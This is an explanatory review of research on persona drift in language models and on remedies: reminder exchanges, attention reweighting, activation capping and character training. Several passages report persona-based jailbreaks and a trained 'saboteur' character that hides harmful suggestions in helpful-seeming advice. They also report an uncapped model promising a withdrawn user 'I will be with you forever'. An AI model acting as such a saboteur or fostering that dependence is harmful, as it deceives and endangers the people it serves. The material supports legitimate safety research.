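Conversations that settle are more predictable than ones that wander, but they can settle far from where they began. The audit, for example, went from the dark web to Buddhist phrases before it settled.

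An ideal predictor also settles on one character, but rarely on one that was unlikely at the start. An attractor can capture most runs even if the model initially gave that ending a low probability. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by having one copy write both sides of the conversation as a single document, sampling at a temperature of 1, and comparing the endings with those of real self-play. If bliss were equally common in both, it would already have been part of the model's predictions, and the exchange between copies would have added little.

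## What keeps a character in place or brings it back?

A conversation that has settled into a pattern is unlikely to leave it on its own. Researchers have tried to hold a character in place, or bring it back, by changing the model's input text, its attention to that text, its activations or its weights. Any user can add text, but the other three methods require access to the network.

### One short exchange

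Ding and colleagues tried a simple remedy in their coding sessions. Before asking a model about its tastes and experiences, they inserted two user messages, each with a scripted reply, about 78 tokens in total. In one message they reminded the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about the user. In the other they asked for a one-line command and showed an example.

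With the reminder, answers from nearly all the models measured scored close to 3, the top of the scale for sounding like the default assistant. Putting the reminder in the system prompt of four Claude models worked slightly less well.

| Model | After filler | After the real session | With the inserted exchange | With a system-prompt reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.85 |
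| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 | 2.57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 | 2.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 | 2.50 |

The reminder raised scores well above their original level, although Ding and colleagues describe its effect as restoring the original persona. Sonnet 4.5 scored only 1.47 after meaningless filler, and Opus 4.1 rose by almost two points although it had not drifted. The reminder's wording probably explains this, because it states that the model has no preferences, and a model gets full marks on the scale for disclaiming them. The exchange may therefore have supplied the expected answer more than it restored the original persona.

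Part of the improvement came from inserting any exchange at all, rather than from the assistant's character. In tests on Claude Sonnet 5, Ding and colleagues replaced the exchange with placebos of the same shape, such as requests for unit conversions or short headings. The average score was 1.54 with nothing inserted, 1.90 to 2.16 with the placebos and 2.91 with the real exchange, so between a quarter and a half of the gain could come from any brief, orderly interruption. For strict output formats that the exchange had not demonstrated, a placebo worked about as well as the real exchange. Sonnet 5 followed these formats 82.1% of the time with nothing inserted, 89.4% with a placebo and 90.2% with the real exchange.

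Sonnet 5 still scored near the maximum on the persona questions when they came about 100 assistant messages after the exchange, whereas the effect of restating the session's original goal faded. This is a little surprising if distance alone weakens an instruction. A question about a favourite language closely matches a reminder about preferences, which may help the model attend to the reminder even when it is far back in the text.

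The exchange worked no better than repeating the instruction. When Ding and colleagues gave Sonnet 5 the same instruction before the session and again just before the question, without any example, the model scored 2.99.

### What a reminder should contain

The default assistant may be easy to bring back because post-training has already made it the most likely character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, from September 2026, tested reminders on a harder case, where models had to maintain an assigned role. Each model played a student with high or moderate symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who was telling a friend, played by another model, about the school day.

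Leins, Haase and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Every four turns, four judge models rated the latest segment on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. Some conversations had no reminders. In others, the model received either its full persona description again or a two-sentence request to remember its persona. The reminders came on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value.

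In another condition, a monitoring model compared each symptom's current score with its starting score and wrote a new instruction to suit the situation. For example, the model might tell the student to sound more restless.

| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Slowing of the later decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Request to remember | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
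| Request to remember | When drift appeared | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | When drift appeared | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | When drift appeared | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no clear overall advantage over sending reminders on a fixed schedule. The scores crossed the threshold so often that the models typically received four or five general reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule. The content of the reminders mattered more than their timing. Repeating the full description worked somewhat better than asking the model to remember it, and the specific instructions worked best by a wide margin.

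The 87% figure covers only the decline after the second rating, when reminders could first have an effect. Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 7.7 points with specific instructions, compared with 19.9 without reminders, so the total decline was about 61% smaller. Earlier reminders might have prevented more of the decline.

The monitor also used the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored. As with Ding and colleagues' exchange, the most successful text was the one closest to the test. A model that mentions fidgeting whenever its fidgeting score drops may satisfy the judges without being a more convincing student. The study had no human raters to check this. It also didn't test specific instructions on a fixed schedule, so its results can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the timing.

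The software removed each reminder from the context after one reply. Under the fixed schedule, scores rose by 0.8 points on average across intervals that included a full description and fell by 5.2 across intervals that didn't. The intervals without a reminder include the steep early decline, which exaggerates the difference, but the pattern suggests one reply in character was not enough to keep the model in character. Leaving the reminders in the transcript would test whether their effect lasts longer when the model can still read them.

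### Making the model attend to its instructions

If a role fades because the model pays less attention to the system prompt, another remedy is to increase that attention directly. Li and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2024, called split-softmax. With π again as the system prompt's share of a token's attention, and α as the attention to one earlier token, the method changes each α to

α′ = α × πᵏ / π for tokens in the system prompt,

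α′ = α × (1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π) for all other tokens.

The new weights still add up to one. The exponent k lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values have a stronger effect.

Suppose the system prompt receives 4% of the attention and k is 0.5. Its new share is √0.04, or 20%, so the method multiplies the attention to each system prompt token by five. If the original share later falls from 4% to 1%, the new share only halves, from 20% to 10%, so the method slows the loss of attention but doesn't stop it.

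Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt before user messages, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Both methods made the model follow its instructions better but lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax did at least as well as repetition on average and used no extra space in the context. But when they compared the rounds separately at a similar small loss of accuracy, split-softmax did better in the early rounds and repetition did better in the late rounds, which matter more for a remedy against drift. The comparison used only five system prompts, one from each of their categories.

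A third method, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. In tests, it worked very well in the first round but not in later ones, possibly because the model's earlier replies already reveal the role, so removing the system prompt makes less difference as the conversation grows.

Split-softmax is now mainly of historical interest. Saving space was a bigger advantage with the Llama 2 models, which had a context window of only 4,096 tokens, than it is with current context windows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* describes a successor by Robinette and colleagues (2026), Instruction-Guided Attention, which gives instructions and the rest of the context separate attention pathways. Robinette and colleagues tested it alongside simpler remedies, such as repeating or summarising the instructions, and improved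 compliance in long contexts by up to 79%.

Ordinary post-training also has some of this effect. Li and colleagues found that the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave more attention to the system prompt than the base version did, though that attention still declined over the conversation.

### Capping the activations

The methods above strengthen an instruction. Activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis*, needs no instruction, because it limits how far a model can move from its default assistant. At each chosen layer, the software updates the residual stream vector h of every token:

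h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is at or above τ, the minimum is zero and h stays the same. Otherwise the update moves h along the axis to position τ.

Here is an example in two dimensions, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 2.5. A token with h = (3, −1) has the position

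3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1.0,

which is 1.5 too low. The update adds 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives h = (3.9, 0.2), whose position is 2.34 + 0.16 = 2.5. At right angles to the axis, nothing has changed. A token with h = (3, 2) has a position of 3.4, so the cap leaves it alone. Ordinary steering would have added the same vector to both tokens and pushed the second to 4.9, although it needed no correction.

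To choose τ, Lu and colleagues tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the positions of the answers they had used to map persona space. They found that the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They report that the default assistant's average position is also roughly at this percentile, which is surprisingly low for a persona near one end of the axis. A cap at the assistant's own average will adjust many ordinary replies as well as extreme ones, unless the positions are very skewed.

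Capping one layer was not enough, so Lu and colleagues tried bands of different widths and depths. They settled on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They applied the cap at every token, which is probably necessary because a change in the later layers has little effect on what earlier layers read from the cache.

With these settings, the rate of harmful answers to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60% in relative terms. A model that had answered harmfully 80% of the time would still do so about 32% of the time, far more often than when asked the same kinds of questions without a jailbreak.

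The cap did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved it. But Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and tests, so results on new ones might be a little worse. None of the four tests measured role-play or fiction, where such a cap would be most likely to hurt performance.

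The cap also changed how models behaved in longer conversations. In one, a simulated user was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience and withdrew from other people. Qwen promised "I will be with you forever" without the cap, but when capped it offered emotional support while encouraging contact with others. In the conversation about AI consciousness, the capped Qwen expressed doubt where the uncapped Qwen had endorsed the user's theory. These were replays with fixed user messages, so they don't show how the user would have responded to the better replies.

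Ding and colleagues tried to restore the assistant's manner by steering along this same axis, but failed. After a coding session, Qwen 3 32B's position on the axis recovered as they increased the steering strength, but the judge's score fell by 0.24 points. They steered only one layer, which Lu and colleagues had found to be too little for capping, so this isn't a direct test of the cap. Still, a developer who uses capping should check the text as well as the activations.

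Using the cap also requires access to the network's internals, and Lu and colleagues leave its use in real products as an open problem. The axis differs between languages and may not keep its meaning over a long conversation, so one value of τ could be too strict in some settings and too loose in others.

### Rewarding consistency

A more permanent remedy is to train the model to stay in character. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* for models that play people, such as a patient talking to a therapist. A model playing a depressed patient might become cheerful after a single kind remark. Their prompts already included a reminder at every step to stay in the role, and they regenerated replies that dropped the role, but the inconsistencies remained.

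They measured consistency in three ways, using a judge model. The simplest is

consistency = (1/T) Σ J(P, rₜ),

where P is the persona prompt, rₜ is the character's line at turn t, T is the number of lines, and J is 1 if the judge finds the line compatible with the prompt and 0 if not. If 14 of 20 lines fit, the score is 0.7. The second measure compares each line with all the earlier ones, and a line counts as consistent only if it contradicts none of them. For the third, the judge checks whether answers inferred from the dialogue so far still match answers taken from the prompt. This can reveal a gradual change of belief even when no single line is an obvious contradiction.

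These scores then served as rewards in training. The model generated whole conversations with a partner and received a reward for each reply, and training adjusted its weights to increase those rewards. Because its input included the full dialogue each time, the model could learn to stay consistent with things said many turns earlier.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that training reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. On their project page, they report that the trained model outperformed the original 8-billion-parameter Llama by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 37.6% in mental health dialogues and 20.6% in teaching dialogues. Its consistency with the prompt stayed high as the dialogues got longer, and human raters also noticed the improvement.

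Rewarding consistency can also discourage changes that ought to happen. A simulated patient who stayed equally depressed through every session could get a perfect score, although therapy aims to change how patients feel. A simulated student who never learned anything could also score well. To avoid this, the persona prompt would have to describe how the character may develop as well as how it begins.

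### Training a different default

Assigned roles fade toward the default assistant, so developers can also try to make the desired character the default. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the first open method for this, though companies had already developed private ones. The researchers trained 11 assistant characters, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones, into three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

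For each character, the researchers first wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease" for a humorous assistant. A stronger model answered many prompts while following these statements, and the researchers trained a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. They then had the smaller model write 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 ten-turn conversations between copies of itself, and trained it on this text to fill in details that the statements left out.

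To measure the result, Maiya and colleagues had the model choose one of two traits to adopt, without naming it, and a judge model inferred the choice from the reply. From 25,000 such choices, they ranked about 150 traits by how much the model favoured them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterward, so the models had ended up with similar characters.

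The trained characters resisted prompts designed to break them better than characters produced by system prompts or steering did, and the models lost little or no ability on common benchmarks. This fits the inference account, since training changes the prior and a system prompt only adds evidence. Resistance to deliberate attacks is only indirect evidence about slow drift. Running these models through hundred-round conversations, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did with prompted roles, would test drift directly.

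Training makes a character more stable, whether the character is good or harmful. One of the 11 characters that Maiya and colleagues trained was a saboteur that hides harmful suggestions in apparently helpful advice. Training is also less flexible than prompting, since each new character needs its own training run. But the team stores each character as a small set of additional weights, so a company could keep several and load the one it needs.

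### The assistant or the assigned role?

A remedy that protects the default assistant can interfere with an assigned role. For example, reminding the model that it is an AI without preferences could disrupt its role as a grumpy wizard in a children's game. Training for helpfulness can cause the same conflict even without such a remedy. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that it tends to produce overly cheerful personas, which makes it harder to simulate someone depressed or disagreeable.

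Capping may be less restrictive than this suggests. When Lu and colleagues gave the capped Qwen the role of a broker of inside information, it took on the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. That is close to ideal for a product that needs a colourful but harmless character, but it could seriously limit a novelist who needs a convincing villain. It would be useful to have readers compare fiction and role-play written with and without the cap.

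Danilov and colleagues found that steering the assistant's trait features in Gemma changed the characters the model played but not those in stories it wrote. If a cap works similarly, it would interfere more with a model speaking as a pirate than with one writing a story about a pirate.

Keeping a role's description in the context doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it. *ANIMASK* (2026) replayed forty stories with six models playing the characters, and the plots moved away from the originals even though the personas remained recognisable. When the researchers removed the persona at individual decisions, they found that the model's default behaviour already matched most of the persona's description, and that this default limited the character's behaviour where the two differed. A villain may therefore keep a menacing voice while making the choices an assistant would make, and a reminder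 that restores the voice might not change those choices.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) makes a related distinction for long-running AI agents. It examines a "persona anchoring failure", in which an agent's persona was no longer in the system-level instructions but was still visible in the conversation. It also examines whether an agent that seems to recover is really acting as the persona again.

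Researchers can also anchor a model's internal state to an assigned role. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) compares the model's state at each turn with several possible answers to a question. Training pulls the state toward the answer the character would give and pushes it away from the others, which penalises movement back toward a generic persona.

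A developer could similarly use the direction that separates the sea captain from the default assistant to build a cap that keeps the captain in character. But Lu and colleagues found that models further from the assistant tended to give more harmful answers, so the cap might also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The developer would need to measure both how well the model stays in character and how often it refuses such requests.
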